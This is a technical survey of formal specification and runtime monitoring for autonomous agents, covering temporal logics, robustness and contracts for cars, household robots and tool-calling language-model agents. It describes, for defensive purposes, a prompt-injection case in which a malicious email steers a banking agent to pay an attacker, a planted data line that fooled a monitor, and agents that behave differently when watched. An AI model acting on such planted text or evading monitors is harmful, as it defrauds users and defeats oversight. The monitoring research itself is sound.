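# Specifying and Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Agents Across Simulators

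## What is being checked: agents, simulators, traces and safety rules

An autonomous agent is a system that repeatedly observes an environment and chooses actions in it. Examples include self-driving cars, household robots, and language models that carry out requests by calling software tools to search files, send payments or change a database. Developers test agents in simulators, which are programs that compute how a road, a house or a set of tools responds to each action. To find out whether an agent is safe, they need a specification, which states exactly what the agent must not do, and verification, which checks the agent's behaviour against the specification. Most of the basic ideas date from the 1970s and 1980s, when the programs that were hard to check were operating systems and others that ran several processes at once.

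### Runs and traces

A run in a simulator is a loop. The agent observes the current state and picks an action, the simulator computes the next state, and this repeats until the task ends or time runs out. The trace is the time-ordered record of the states, events and actions. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, which describes a monitoring system for driving and household agents, write a run as

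v₀ –a₁→ v₁ –a₂→ v₂ → …

where each v holds the values of all the variables that describe the agent and its surroundings, and each a is an action. For an agent that calls tools, Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, record each step as the name of the tool, the arguments, the result that came back and the position in the sequence.

Checking traces can reveal differences between runs that have the same outcome. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of an agent that answers questions about a code base. In one run it searches the code, opens a file and answers from what it found. In another it gives the same answer from memory. Both runs pass a test of the final answer, and they can be distinguished only by their traces. Answering from memory becomes harmful when the code changes and the memory is out of date.

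A trace, however, records only some of what a system does. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, point out that there are potentially infinitely many ways to describe a system's behavior, and that the choice of events to record limits which properties can be stated. If a house simulator logs the robot's position but not whether the stove is on, no rule that depends on whether the stove is on can be checked on its traces, however expressive the specification language. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, on recorded attacks from existing agent-security benchmarks, the value of formal checking depended as much on what the traces contained as on what the specification language could express.

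Bartocci and colleagues also distinguish a property, which is a set of acceptable traces, from a specification, which is a text that defines such a set. English is a poor specification language because the same sentence can define several different sets. A specification with an exact meaning classifies every possible trace as acceptable or unacceptable, and an agent satisfies it if every trace the agent can produce is acceptable.

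### A stove and a car

Wang and Wei describe a household robot whose user asks it to make dinner. The robot puts water on to boil. Then a second request arrives, to fetch a package from the front porch, and a robot that treats the two jobs independently walks out and leaves the stove on. Nothing unsafe has happened yet, but the risk grows with every minute. A slightly adapted version of their safety requirement is:

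> The robot must never be out of the kitchen for ten minutes on end while the stove is on.

Call this the stove rule. The words "on end" mean that separate absences do not add up. Here is an invented trace that breaks it:

| Time | What happens | Unbroken absence with the stove on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18:00 | Robot turns the stove on | 0 min |
| 18:04 | Robot leaves for the porch | 0 min |
| 18:12 | Robot comes back | 8 min, then reset |
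| 18:13 | Robot leaves again | 0 min |
| 18:23 | Robot still out, stove still on | 10 min: violation |

If someone in the kitchen had turned the stove off at 18:20, the same walk would have been acceptable.

The other example is the gap rule, which requires a car to always keep at least 2 m from the vehicle ahead. A single measurement of 1.9 m is enough to show a violation, but no single snapshot can show that the stove rule has been broken. The snapshots at 18:14 and 18:23 are identical (stove on, robot on the porch), so only the time since the robot left can determine whether the rule is broken. Checking the stove rule therefore requires a clock, and Wang and Wei include elapsed time outside the kitchen among the things to track, along with the state of the stove and the robot's location.

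### Safety and liveness

Both rules are safety properties. *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) introduced, for programs, the distinction between safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In the paper's worked example of safety, one process puts messages into a buffer and another takes them out, and Lamport proves that the first never puts a message into a full buffer. The example of liveness is that a program terminates if its input is correct. For the robot, "dinner eventually reaches the table" would be a liveness property.

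Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this into mathematics. Let σ be an infinite sequence of states, σ[..i] its first i states, and P a property. Then P is a safety property if the following holds for every σ:

If σ is not in P, there is an i such that σ[..i]β is not in P for any continuation β.

Every run that violates a safety property has a point by which the violation has happened, and nothing afterwards can undo it. Once the robot has been out for ten minutes with the stove on, coming back does not undo the violation. By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β that puts αβ in P. For example, "dinner eventually arrives" is a liveness property because dinner could still arrive, however late it is.

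Many rules are neither pure safety properties nor pure liveness properties. "The robot serves dinner, and until then it stays in the kitchen" has a safety half (it does not leave before serving) and a liveness half (it serves at some point). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property can be split this way into a safety property and a liveness property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows that the split is useful in practice because the two halves call for different proofs. A safety proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, still holds after every possible step, and rules out the bad event. A liveness proof has to show that the program keeps getting closer to its goal and cannot do so forever without reaching it.

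Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. No finite part of a trace can violate "the robot eventually turns the stove off", but "the robot turns the stove off within an hour of lighting it" is violated if the stove is still on when the hour is up. The deadline allows the rule to fail while the agent is still running, but whoever writes the rule has to justify the time limit. Elkoussy and Perez use their rules to block tool calls before they execute, but they check rules of the form "every opened file must eventually be closed" only after the run ends, because until then the agent might still close the file.

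### What a single run can settle

A single trace that violates a safety property is enough to refute it. If the car came within 1.9 m of a truck in one simulated run, then the claim that it always keeps at least 2 m away in that simulator is false, no matter how many other runs satisfy it.

A clean trace is much weaker evidence. While the run is still going, the next observation may violate the rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) therefore argues that a monitor (a program that reads a finite trace and gives a verdict) should have a third verdict, inconclusive, besides true and false. Once the run has ended without a violation, the monitor can report that this run obeyed the rule. But "the robot obeys the stove rule" is a claim about all the runs the robot could produce, and even a thousand clean runs do not establish it.

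Lamport argued that one cannot test every possible execution of a program with several processes, because the processes can interleave in too many ways. Two processes of twenty steps each can interleave in about 138 billion orders. For an agent in traffic, the possibilities also include continuous positions and speeds, and the behaviour of everyone else on the road.

### Three ways of checking

Proving safety from a model requires a mathematical description of the agent and its environment that covers every behaviour of interest. The result applies to every run of the model, but as Leucker and Schallhart note, the real system may behave slightly differently. Large models are also hard to check, because the number of states tends to grow very quickly as parts are added.

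Sampling or searching simulated runs requires a simulator and a copy of the agent that runs in it, but no knowledge of the agent's internals. It yields concrete violations or, if the runs are a random sample, an estimate of how often violations occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) covers the algorithms. This approach falls short of a proof of safety, but proofs are hard to scale. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Black-Box Safety Validation*, methods that use knowledge of a system's design had improved for small neural networks but did not extend to the large ones used in practice.

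*Monitoring real runs* requires a monitor and access to what the deployed agent does. The monitor checks the run directly, without relying on a model, but its verdict does not cover runs that have not happened. Leucker and Schallhart remark that a monitor built into the finished system amounts to "testing forever".

Proof and monitoring differ in computational difficulty as well as coverage. A proof has to show that one set of traces lies inside another, while a monitor only has to decide whether one trace belongs to a set. Leucker and Schallhart note that deciding containment is PSPACE-complete when the sets are described by nondeterministic finite automata, which with known algorithms means exponential time in the worst case. Deciding membership is easy by comparison. The approaches still have enough in common that the textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues,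 presents the search for failures, the estimation of failure probabilities, formal analysis and runtime monitoring within a single framework.

### From operating systems to language models

The formal language for such rules goes back to Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*. Earlier theories of correctness dealt with programs that take an input, compute and stop. An operating system is not supposed to stop, so its correctness has to be defined by the order of events over time, such as the system eventually granting a request whenever one arrives. Pnueli proposed temporal logic for expressing such requirements and concentrated on two kinds, that something always holds and that something eventually follows. Pnueli mentions that the framework also applies to programs that drive robots, and even to biological systems, as long as they move in discrete steps.

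Temporal logic made it possible to state such rules exactly, and algorithms for checking them came a few years later. In 1981, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and, independently, Joseph Sifakis in France founded model checking, an algorithmic way to decide whether a model satisfies a temporal-logic formula. If the model does not, the algorithm returns a counterexample run, as *Model Checking*, by Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis, explains. Runtime verification, which checks actual executions, grew out of model checking and became a field under that name with a workshop in 2001.

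The older methods work poorly for learned agents because nobody wrote down the logic by which a neural network decides. Seshia, Torfah and colleagues (2021) presented a tutorial on the problem, *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, at the runtime-verification conference in October 2021. Language-model agents made the problem harder. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues that these models are opaque, random in their outputs and continually updated, which makes formal verification before deployment impractical and monitoring the natural choice. Research has largely turned to monitoring. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and judged runtime monitoring the most mature means of enforcing safety rules on such agents. But they gave seven of the field's nine principal claims the lowest grade of certainty, mostly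 because each rests on one or two studies in a narrow domain.

### Where the randomness comes from

Two runs of the same test may produce different traces for any of three reasons, and it matters which one applies.

- **The agent's choices.** A language model usually samples its output, so the same request can lead to different actions. The robot may turn the stove off before going to the porch on Monday and forget on Tuesday.
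- **The environment.** The user may or may not call the robot away, and the truck ahead may or may not brake. A simulator typically draws such events from probability distributions that a person chose.
- **The simulator's own execution.** Many simulators run the physics, the sensors and the agent as separate processes, and the operating system decides which goes first. This is Lamport's old problem inside the test equipment. A sensor message that arrives one step late could turn a gap of 2.02 m into one of 1.98 m, though neither the car's software nor the traffic has changed.

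A tester can find out whether the agent, the random draws or the simulator makes traces differ by fixing two of them and varying the third. For example, if the tester replays the same recorded actions in two simulators, with the same scenario and random draws, and the traces differ, the simulator is the cause.

Statistics from ordinary runs do not separate the agent's behavior from the effects of the simulated house and the simulator. Wang and Wei, for example, use recorded traces to estimate how likely a household agent is to move from one situation to another. In their stove example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those cases (16.85%) the stove was on in the next situation. That figure may predict well in the same simulator, but there is no reason to expect the same number in another one.

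A safety rule that something must never happen prohibits even a violation that occurs once in a million runs. The probability of a violation still affects how hard it is to find and whether the risk is acceptable.

### Why one rule for several simulators

Using one safety rule with one definition of distance in every simulator keeps differences in measurement from distorting comparisons, though writing a separate check for each simulator would often be quicker. Suppose one simulator's built-in check measures the gap between two cars from bumper to bumper and another's measures it from centre to centre. For ordinary cars the two figures differ by more than four metres, so a car that fails the gap rule in one simulator could easily pass it in the other without driving any differently.

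Reuse is another reason, and it has some experimental support, though the experiments tested several uses of a rule, not several simulators. Elkoussy and Perez used one set of rules to score finished runs, to intervene before tool calls and to train a model, partly to keep testing, deployment and training consistent. Blocking a bad call once with a warning improved compliance in five of seven models. Training a small model on a reward built mainly from the compliance score raised its accuracy by 38 percentage points and its compliance by 17.5 points on kinds of task not in the training data. The tasks were artificial, with tools that did integer arithmetic under names like "tool_a", so the size of these gains may differ in real work. ProbGuard supports reuse in a different way. Wang and Wei applied the same form of rule, that the agent never reaches an unsafe state, to both cars and household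 robots, and changed only the definition of "unsafe".

Checking the same rule in a second simulator can also provide independent confirmation. Every simulator has errors, and a search for violations is liable to find them, because a physics bug can produce a near-collision as readily as bad driving can. If the car breaks the gap rule in two simulators whose developers wrote the physics separately, a bug in one of them no longer explains the result. Finding no violations in two simulators is likewise stronger evidence than finding none in one, unless both took their braking model from the same place. If the verdicts differ, the wording of the rule is not the cause, since both simulators used the same rule.

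## Choosing a formal language for the rule

The gap rule and the stove rule can each be stated in one English sentence, but they need different formal languages because the gap rule depends on a measured distance and the stove rule depends on elapsed time. A rule that allows an agent to pay only people its user has approved needs a language that can refer to individual payees.

These languages build rules from predicates, such as "the stove is on", which are true or false at each moment of a trace. The connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then) combine predicates, and temporal operators extend them over time. The languages differ in what a predicate can contain and what the temporal operators can measure. The simplest language that fits the rule is usually the best choice, because richer languages make proofs harder. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics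 and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* that verification problems are generally decidable for linear temporal logic, meaning that an algorithm can always settle them, and generally undecidable for signal temporal logic, the usual choice for measured quantities.

### Order of events

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the language Pnueli proposed for programs in 1977. It treats a trace as a sequence of positions, each with a list of the predicates that are true there. If φ and ψ are formulas, then at a given position:

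- X φ ("next") holds if φ holds at the next position.
- F φ ("eventually") holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
- G φ ("always") holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds if ψ holds now or later, and φ holds at every position before that.
- O φ ("once") holds if φ holds now or held at some earlier position.

The order of the symbols changes what a formula means. Tumova and colleagues give an example formula for a robot that has to avoid an epoxy floor, and the relevant part is ¬G epoxy. Taken literally, that only forbids the robot from being on the epoxy all the time. The formula that keeps the robot off the epoxy at all times is G ¬epoxy.

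Pnueli's logic describes infinite runs, but a test run ends. Most work on tool-calling agents therefore uses LTL on finite traces, where the operators range only over the recorded steps. This can change a formula's meaning. On an infinite run, G F kitchen means that the robot visits the kitchen infinitely often. On a finite trace, it holds exactly when the robot is in the kitchen at the last step, so a patrol rule copied from a robotics textbook would constrain only where the robot ends up.

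Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write the rule that a customer-service agent may issue a refund only after a policy check as

(¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund

The formula means that either no refund happens until a check does, or no refund happens at all. The right half is needed because "until" requires the check to take place eventually. Without that half, the agent would fail in every conversation where nobody asked for a refund. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) builds this distinction into its rule language. Its "Before" constraint applies only if the agent makes the later call, while its "Seq" constraint requires the whole sequence of calls.

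Past-time operators shorten the refund rule to G(refund → O check), which means "whenever a refund happens, a check has happened". If each position holds one tool call, the two formulas accept the same traces. The past-time version is easier to read, and whether a refund satisfies it depends only on what has already happened.

A rule meant for several simulators should avoid the operator "next" (X), because its meaning depends on how a run is divided into positions. Tumova and colleagues list several ways to turn a robot's movement into positions, including starting a new position whenever a predicate changes and taking one at fixed time intervals. Their example includes G(kitchen → X room), which requires the robot to go straight from the kitchen to the meeting room. A robot that does this satisfies the formula if a new position starts only when a predicate changes. If the simulator logs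 ten positions a second, the same robot violates it, because the position after "kitchen" is usually "kitchen" again. Xiao and colleagues use one position per agent action, so their "next" means the agent's next action and skips the tool's reply. Formulas built from the other operators are unaffected by repeated positions.

Tools for LTL are mature. *LogicGuard* (2025), which supervises language-model agents in household tasks and Minecraft, relies on Spot, a library dating from 2004.

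### Deadlines

Metric temporal logic (MTL) attaches time intervals to the operators. F[0,10] φ means that φ holds at some moment within the next ten minutes, and G[0,10] φ that it holds throughout them. For the stove rule, let "out" stand for "the stove is on and the robot is not in the kitchen". The rule is then

G F[0,10] ¬out

The formula requires that, at every moment, the stove is off or the robot is in the kitchen at some point within the next ten minutes. In the previous section's invented trace, the absence that began at 18:04 is harmless because the robot was back at 18:12. The formula fails at 18:13 because "out" holds from then until 18:23.

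The end of the recording causes trouble here too. Suppose it stops at 18:20, when the robot has been away for seven minutes. On a finite trace "eventually" is false if no witness appears, so the formula fails and the robot gets the blame for a violation that has not happened. A version that refers to the past avoids this:

G ¬(out S[10,∞) out)

The operator S ("since") is the past-time counterpart of "until". The formula forbids the condition in brackets, which means that "out" held at some moment at least ten minutes ago and has held ever since. The formula first fails at 18:23, so a recording that ends at 18:20 contains no violation. Whether the interval includes ten also matters. Wang and colleagues worded their requirement in *ProbGuard* as "more than 10 minutes", which would make the interval (10,∞) and allow an absence of exactly ten minutes.

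A deadline should be in seconds or minutes rather than simulation steps. Wang and colleagues check a traffic rule of the form G(trigger → F[0,100] response), which requires the car to start moving within 100 time units once the light is green and the way is clear. In Apollo, the driving system they used, a unit is one control cycle of 100 milliseconds, so the car has ten seconds. In a simulator where a unit is a 50-millisecond step, the same formula would give the car five seconds.

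Many test environments cannot support such rules. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for checking household agents, leaves out timed constraints such as the stove rule because current household simulators lack accurate timing. For tool-calling agents, *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* found no real timestamps in any of the three security benchmarks it examined, so it had to test timed rules on logs written for the purpose. In these logs, the same data export passes if the user's consent is 12 hours old and fails if it is 48 hours old.

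We can avoid MTL by having the simulator compute a predicate "out for ten minutes" and then writing a plain G ¬out_for_ten. The main rule that Wang and colleagues use has this shape, and they leave the definition of "unsafe" to a domain expert. This approach is simpler and works with more tools. However, each simulator's code must then count the ten minutes. One developer may reset the count when the robot steps into the doorway and another may not, in which case the same formula would express a different rule in each simulator.

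### Measured quantities

Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the time intervals and lets predicates compare numbers. Each predicate has the form f(x) ≥ 0, where x is the vector of measured values and f is any function of them. With the gap in metres, the gap rule becomes

G(gap − 2 ≥ 0)

Because the predicates are numerical, STL can also measure by how much a trace satisfies or violates a formula. This number is the robustness value ρ, and a few clauses define it at any time t:

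- for a predicate f(x) ≥ 0, ρ is the value of f(x) at time t;
- for ¬φ, ρ is minus the robustness of φ;
- for φ ∧ ψ, ρ is the smaller of the two robustness values;
- for φ ∨ ψ, ρ is the larger of the two;
- for "always φ" over an interval, ρ is the minimum of φ's robustness over that interval;
- for "eventually φ" over an interval, ρ is the maximum.

The minimum appears because "always" is a long "and", which is only as strong as its weakest part. Take a car whose gap is measured five times:

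| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap (m) | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Gap − 2 (m) | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

The robustness of the gap rule is the smallest number in the bottom row, 0.5, which means the car kept the rule with half a metre to spare. The robustness would be 6 for the much weaker rule that the gap is eventually at least 2 m. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) states that a positive value guarantees that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that the trace violates it. If the value is zero, the trace may satisfy or violate the formula. Breach is a well-known tool for calculating robustness, and *On the Robustness of Temporal Properties for Stochastic Models* (2013) describes its algorithm as very efficient. Search algorithms use the robustness value to steer towards violations,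 as a later section explains.

The minimum reflects only the smallest margin. A car that held a gap of 2.5 m at all five readings would also score 0.5, even though it stayed close to the limit throughout and the first car came close only once. The average margin distinguishes the two cars (2.5 for the first, 0.5 for the second), but it can't replace the minimum as a safety test because it can be positive for a car that broke the rule. The minimum also covers only the readings, so the true gap could have dipped below 2 m between the fourth and fifth.

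Mixing units causes a subtler problem. Suppose the car must also obey a speed limit and stays 0.4 metres per second below it. The robustness of both rules together is the smaller of the gap rule's 0.5 and the speed rule's 0.4, so the speed rule determines it. Expressing the speed margin in kilometres per hour changes it to 1.44, and the gap rule then determines the result, even though the car drove the same way. Anyone who combines rules this way therefore has to choose a scale for each one first.

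Sometimes the value stops changing where a tester still needs it to change. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for driving agents, measures how badly a car leaves the drivable area. The area of the car that lies outside stops growing once the whole car is off the road, so the benchmark adds the squared distance to the road. For the stove rule, the useful margin is in time. In the invented trace, for example, the robot's first absence ended two minutes before the limit. Tumova and colleagues mention a temporal robustness that measures tolerance to delays.

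### Named objects

LTL, MTL and STL have no good way to express "this payment needs an approval for this payee". The formula G(pay → O approved) accepts a run in which the user approves a payment to a plumber and the agent then pays a thief. One could introduce a separate pair of predicates for every payee, but nobody can list all payees in advance. First-order temporal logic adds variables and "for all":

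G ∀p. (pay(p) → O approved(p))

For every payee p, the agent pays p only after an approval for p. Metric first-order temporal logic also allows time limits, so O[0,24h] would require an approval within the previous 24 hours.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* shows how useful the variable is. In two recorded banking runs, the agent makes the same three calls: it reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one run the money goes to a supplier whose account number the lookup returned, and in the other it goes to an account number that appears only in a malicious email. A check of the final call alone cannot distinguish the two runs. The study compared two rules. The first prohibited unapproved transfers and flagged every transfer, because the recordings contained no approvals. The second flagged only transfers to payees absent from earlier account data.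 In the banking tasks, the second rule reduced false alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection of successful attacks from 79.2% to 70.0%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but when the researchers pooled 700 harmless banking runs from many models, the second rule changed 75 verdicts, and every change removed a false alarm.

The definition of "known payee" mattered as much as the logic. One planted line that looked like an entry in the account data made the monitor accept 94% of the banking transfers it had previously flagged. The researchers changed the definition so that a payee counts as known only if a lookup made by the agent itself had returned the name. This condition is also about the order of events. After the change, none of the planted lines worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. An attacker who controls the lookup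 tool could still get through.

The main tool here is MonPoly. VeriMon covers the same kind of formula and has a machine-checked proof of correctness, and DejaVu handles formulas that have no time limits. Given the same rules and the same log of 483 attacks, all three flagged the same 347, and this agreement is the practical benefit of a language with an exact meaning.

### Places

Distance to the car ahead is a single number, so STL is enough for the gap rule. Spatial logics are for rules about routes and surroundings. Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, develop one called STREL, which adds spatial operators to STL. It represents space as a graph whose nodes are locations or devices and whose edges carry distances, and the graph can change as things move. For a warehouse robot one could write

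G(clear Reach[0,50] charger)

The basic operator "reach" can express the rule that, at every moment, some route of at most 50 m leads from the robot to a charger and passes only through clear locations. *Monitoring Mobile and Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains the other basic operator, "escape", as the possibility of leaving a region by passing only through locations of a given kind. Nenzi and colleagues derive "somewhere", "everywhere" and "surrounded by" from these two. The user chooses how to measure distance, for instance in metres or hops, and that choice is part of the specification. Their tool is MoonLight.

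For robots that handle objects, SpaTiaL offers predicates such as "inside", each with its own robustness value. As *NL2SpaTiaL* (2025) presents it, the value for a round object i inside a round container j is

(rⱼ − δ) − (distance between the centres + rᵢ)

where the r's are radii and δ is a safety margin. An egg of radius 3 cm whose centre lies 8 cm from the centre of a pot of radius 15 cm, with a margin of 1 cm, scores 14 − 11 = 3 cm.

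### Likelihood

To say that the robot almost never breaks the stove rule, a language has to describe how likely the robot's possible runs are. Computation tree logic (CTL) describes the branching of possible futures. A G ¬unsafe means that on every possible future path the robot never reaches an unsafe state. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts a probability in place of "every":

P≥0.99 [G ¬unsafe]

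A rule can require that, from the current state, the probability that the run never becomes unsafe is at least 0.99. No single trace can satisfy or violate such a rule. To check it, a tool needs a model that gives the probability of each next state. The simplest is a Markov chain, and a later section explains how these models work. Wang and colleagues use the model checker PRISM to compute the probability, then compare it with a threshold.

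A PCTL rule needs a time horizon. If an unsafe state can be reached from every state in a finite model, however unlikely the route, an agent that runs forever will reach one with probability 1, so the formula above is false for any agent in that model. Limiting the formula to one dinner makes it meaningful, but an agent with a 0.99 probability of safety per dinner has only about a 2.6% chance of completing 365 independent dinners without a violation. The probability also combines the randomness of the agent, the house and the simulator, in whatever proportions the model contains.

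A CTL formula can make a claim about "every possible future" without using probabilities, but *SENTINEL* evaluates these formulas on a tree that it builds from sampled runs, so its results cover only the futures in the sample.

### Assumptions, guarantees and blame

Suppose a simulator has a bug that moves the truck ahead six metres backwards in a tenth of a second. The gap shrinks to 1.5 m and the gap rule fails, although no driver could have prevented it. An assume-guarantee contract deals with such cases by splitting the specification into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent owes while the assumption holds. For the gap rule, the assumption might be that the vehicle ahead never moves more than 5 m in a tenth of a second, which is 180 km/h. The agent satisfies the contract if every trace it can produce satisfies

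assumption → guarantee

Xiao and colleagues apply this to tool-calling agents. In one example, the assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorised limit. The assumption may use only predicates the environment controls, such as tool results and permissions, so the agent's own actions cannot release it from the guarantee.

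An implication is true whenever its left side is false, so the run with the jumping truck satisfies the contract. Counting it as a pass would be a mistake, since it contains no evidence about the car. Xiao and colleagues avoid this by giving a contract three possible values: the assumption has failed, the agent has violated its guarantee, or neither has happened. A tester can then send runs where the assumption failed to whoever maintains the simulator.

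Timing complicates the question of blame. Say the car comes within 1.9 m of the truck at second 10 and the truck jumps at second 50. Under Xiao and colleagues' definitions, a monitor watching live reports the agent's violation at second 10, but an evaluation of the finished trace finds that the assumption failed and no longer blames the agent. One way to prevent this is to require the gap at every moment up to which the assumption has held:

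G(¬O ¬assumption → gap ≥ 2)

The part before the arrow means that the assumption has never failed so far, so a later glitch cannot excuse an earlier violation.

How much to assume is a matter of judgement. If the rule assumed that the vehicle ahead never brakes hard, it would not apply when that vehicle did brake hard, which is the situation the gap is for. Assumptions that rule out physical impossibilities and broken sensors are easier to defend, though a car on a real road has to cope with broken sensors.

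### When rules conflict

Rules written separately may be impossible to satisfy together. Xiao and colleagues check before any run whether some trace could meet all the assumptions and guarantees at once. If none could, their tool looks for the smallest groups of rules that conflict. Rules that are usually compatible can still conflict in a particular situation. Chang and colleagues cite a case in which a scooter rider fell into the road in front of a Waymo car, and the car swerved into the next lane because it could not avoid the rider while staying in its own.

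Many benchmarks add up weighted scores, so enough comfort and progress can offset a near-collision. A rulebook instead ranks its rules by priority, though it may leave some unranked relative to each other. Chang and colleagues give each rule the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of the rules a car breaks. In their example, four rules have weights 8, 4, 1 and 1, so breaking the top rule alone (8) is worse than breaking the other three together (6).

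*ScenicRules* contains 19 rules, which can be ordered in more than 10³⁵ ways. To make the choice manageable, its Hierarchical Rulebook sorts the rules into groups and ranks the groups. The baseline order is:

1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
2. compliance with the road layout
3. rules that make traffic safer without preventing an immediate danger
4. predictability for other road users
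5. precautions against possible future risks

Progress and passenger comfort come last. Users can reorder the groups, for example by ranking progress above staying on the correct side of the road for an ambulance.

To test whether the ranking matches human judgement, Chang and colleagues used an existing dataset of 92 driving situations, each with several possible trajectories. Annotators had compared pairs of these trajectories and chosen the better one. The baseline rulebook, which was not fitted to these data, agreed with the annotators' combined preference in 80.9% of pairs. A random forest trained on the dataset reached 82.3%, a logistic regression 79.1%, and an earlier rulebook combined with a decision tree 78.4%. The median annotator agreed with the combined preference about 84% of the time, so the rulebook does nearly as well as a typical person, even without the progress and comfort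 rules, which the dataset could not support. However, this agreement does not show that the preferred trajectories were safe, because the annotators judged only which of two was better.

The baseline rulebook and most annotators disagreed about a situation in which several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The rulebook ranks a sudden lane change above holding course because it leaves the most room, while most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. Chang and colleagues suggest that blame explains this, since the pedestrians had caused the lack of space. A strict ranking cannot account for blame unless someone builds it into the rules, for instance as an assumption. Reordering the groups separately for each situation raised agreement to 86%, but the comparison apparently used the same judgements to choose the order and to score it, so the gain on new situations is probably smaller.

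The wording of individual rules also affected the results. By default, the rulebook scores a clearance violation by its largest shortfall, so one reading of 1.2 m against a 2 m limit is worse than ten readings of 1.8 m. Adding up the shortfalls reverses that order, but switching to the sum changed the preferred trajectory in only six pairs. Judging "on the correct side of the road" by the car's centre instead of its whole outline changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and lowered agreement by two percentage points.

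### What these languages cannot express, or express badly

Ordinary past-time LTL has no arithmetic, so counting is awkward and it cannot express a bound on the false-alarm rate over a rolling window. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking systems, recommends a first-order logic with aggregation or a stream language that can compute with numbers. For simple totals, Xiao and colleagues let the monitor keep a counter and treat "at most two transfers so far" as a predicate.

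The languages for single traces cannot compare runs. "The agent gives the same answer whatever the customer's name is" is a statement about pairs of runs, and each run on its own looks fine. Such requirements are hyperproperties. *Flavors of Quantifiers in Hyperlogics* (2025) explains that LTL cannot capture them because it describes one execution at a time. HyperLTL, whose grammar *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) sets out, adds quantifiers over traces and marks each predicate with the trace it belongs to. If the scenario and the random draws are fixed, a simulator should satisfy

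∀π ∀π′. G(brake_π ↔ brake_π′) → G(close_π ↔ close_π′)

One pair of traces is enough to refute the rule that any two runs with the same braking have the same close approaches. Formulas of the form "for every run there is another run such that …" are harder to refute, because no finite collection of traces can show that the other run does not exist. *HyPOLE* (2026) uses that form to train teams of agents in which one agent's decisions should depend on another's.

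A formal rule cannot check the meaning of free text unless somebody turns that meaning into predicates. It is unclear how much this matters, because two studies got very different results on the same 571 records of agent behaviour from the benchmark R-Judge. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* applied five general rules about risky actions. These flagged 23.6% of the unsafe records and 16.3% of the safe ones, and the researchers concluded that most of the unsafe cases leave no structural sign in the trace. Xiao and colleagues caught 87.0% of the unsafe records, and 97.0% of the records they flagged were unsafe. Their predicates can match patterns in what the model reads and writes, and they derived their rules from R-Judge's list of risks. Their result suggests that more harm leaves detectable signs than the first study found, but rules written for one benchmark may do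 worse elsewhere. Both studies attribute many of their misses to harm that depends on what the text means. A classifier could supply a predicate such as "this message is insulting", and the temporal part of the rule would keep its exact meaning, but the verdict would be no more reliable than the classifier.

Deception is even harder to specify. A rule can catch some false statements. For example, G(says_refunded → O refund) fails if the agent reports a refund it never made. But such rules cannot distinguish a lie from a mistake, because a trace does not record intentions, and they miss statements that are true but misleading. A hyperproperty can catch a little more deception by requiring the agent to act the same way in two runs that differ only in signs that someone is watching. Checking this requires such pairs of runs, and it misses an agent that deceives in the same way whether or not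 it is watched.

| What the rule depends on | Language | Example | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order of events | LTL on finite traces | No refund before a policy check | Spot |
| Deadlines | MTL | The stove rule | MonPoly |
| Measured quantities | STL | The gap rule | Breach |
| Named objects | First-order past-time logic | An approval for this payee | MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu |
| Places and routes | STREL | A clear route to a charger | MoonLight |
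| Likelihood | PCTL | Safe with probability at least 0.99 | PRISM |

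## Checking that the formula says what was meant

A formula can be grammatically correct and still express the wrong safety rule. A monitor or model checker will then check the wrong rule without giving any warning. Such mistakes are common even among specialists. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students in a university logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, to translate English sentences into LTL. The students got 47% of the formulas wrong and the researchers 28%. The most frequent mistake was leaving out an "always", which happened in at least one answer to every question.

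### Three mistakes in the stove rule

One correct version of the stove rule is G F[0,10] ¬out, where "out" means that the stove is on and the robot is not in the kitchen. Without the "always" it becomes

F[0,10] ¬out

This version covers only the first ten minutes of the run. A robot that starts in the kitchen satisfies it immediately, whatever it does later.

Another plausible version, which reads well in English, is that whenever the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on, within ten minutes either it is back or the stove is off.

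G(leaves_with_stove_on → F[0,10] ¬out)

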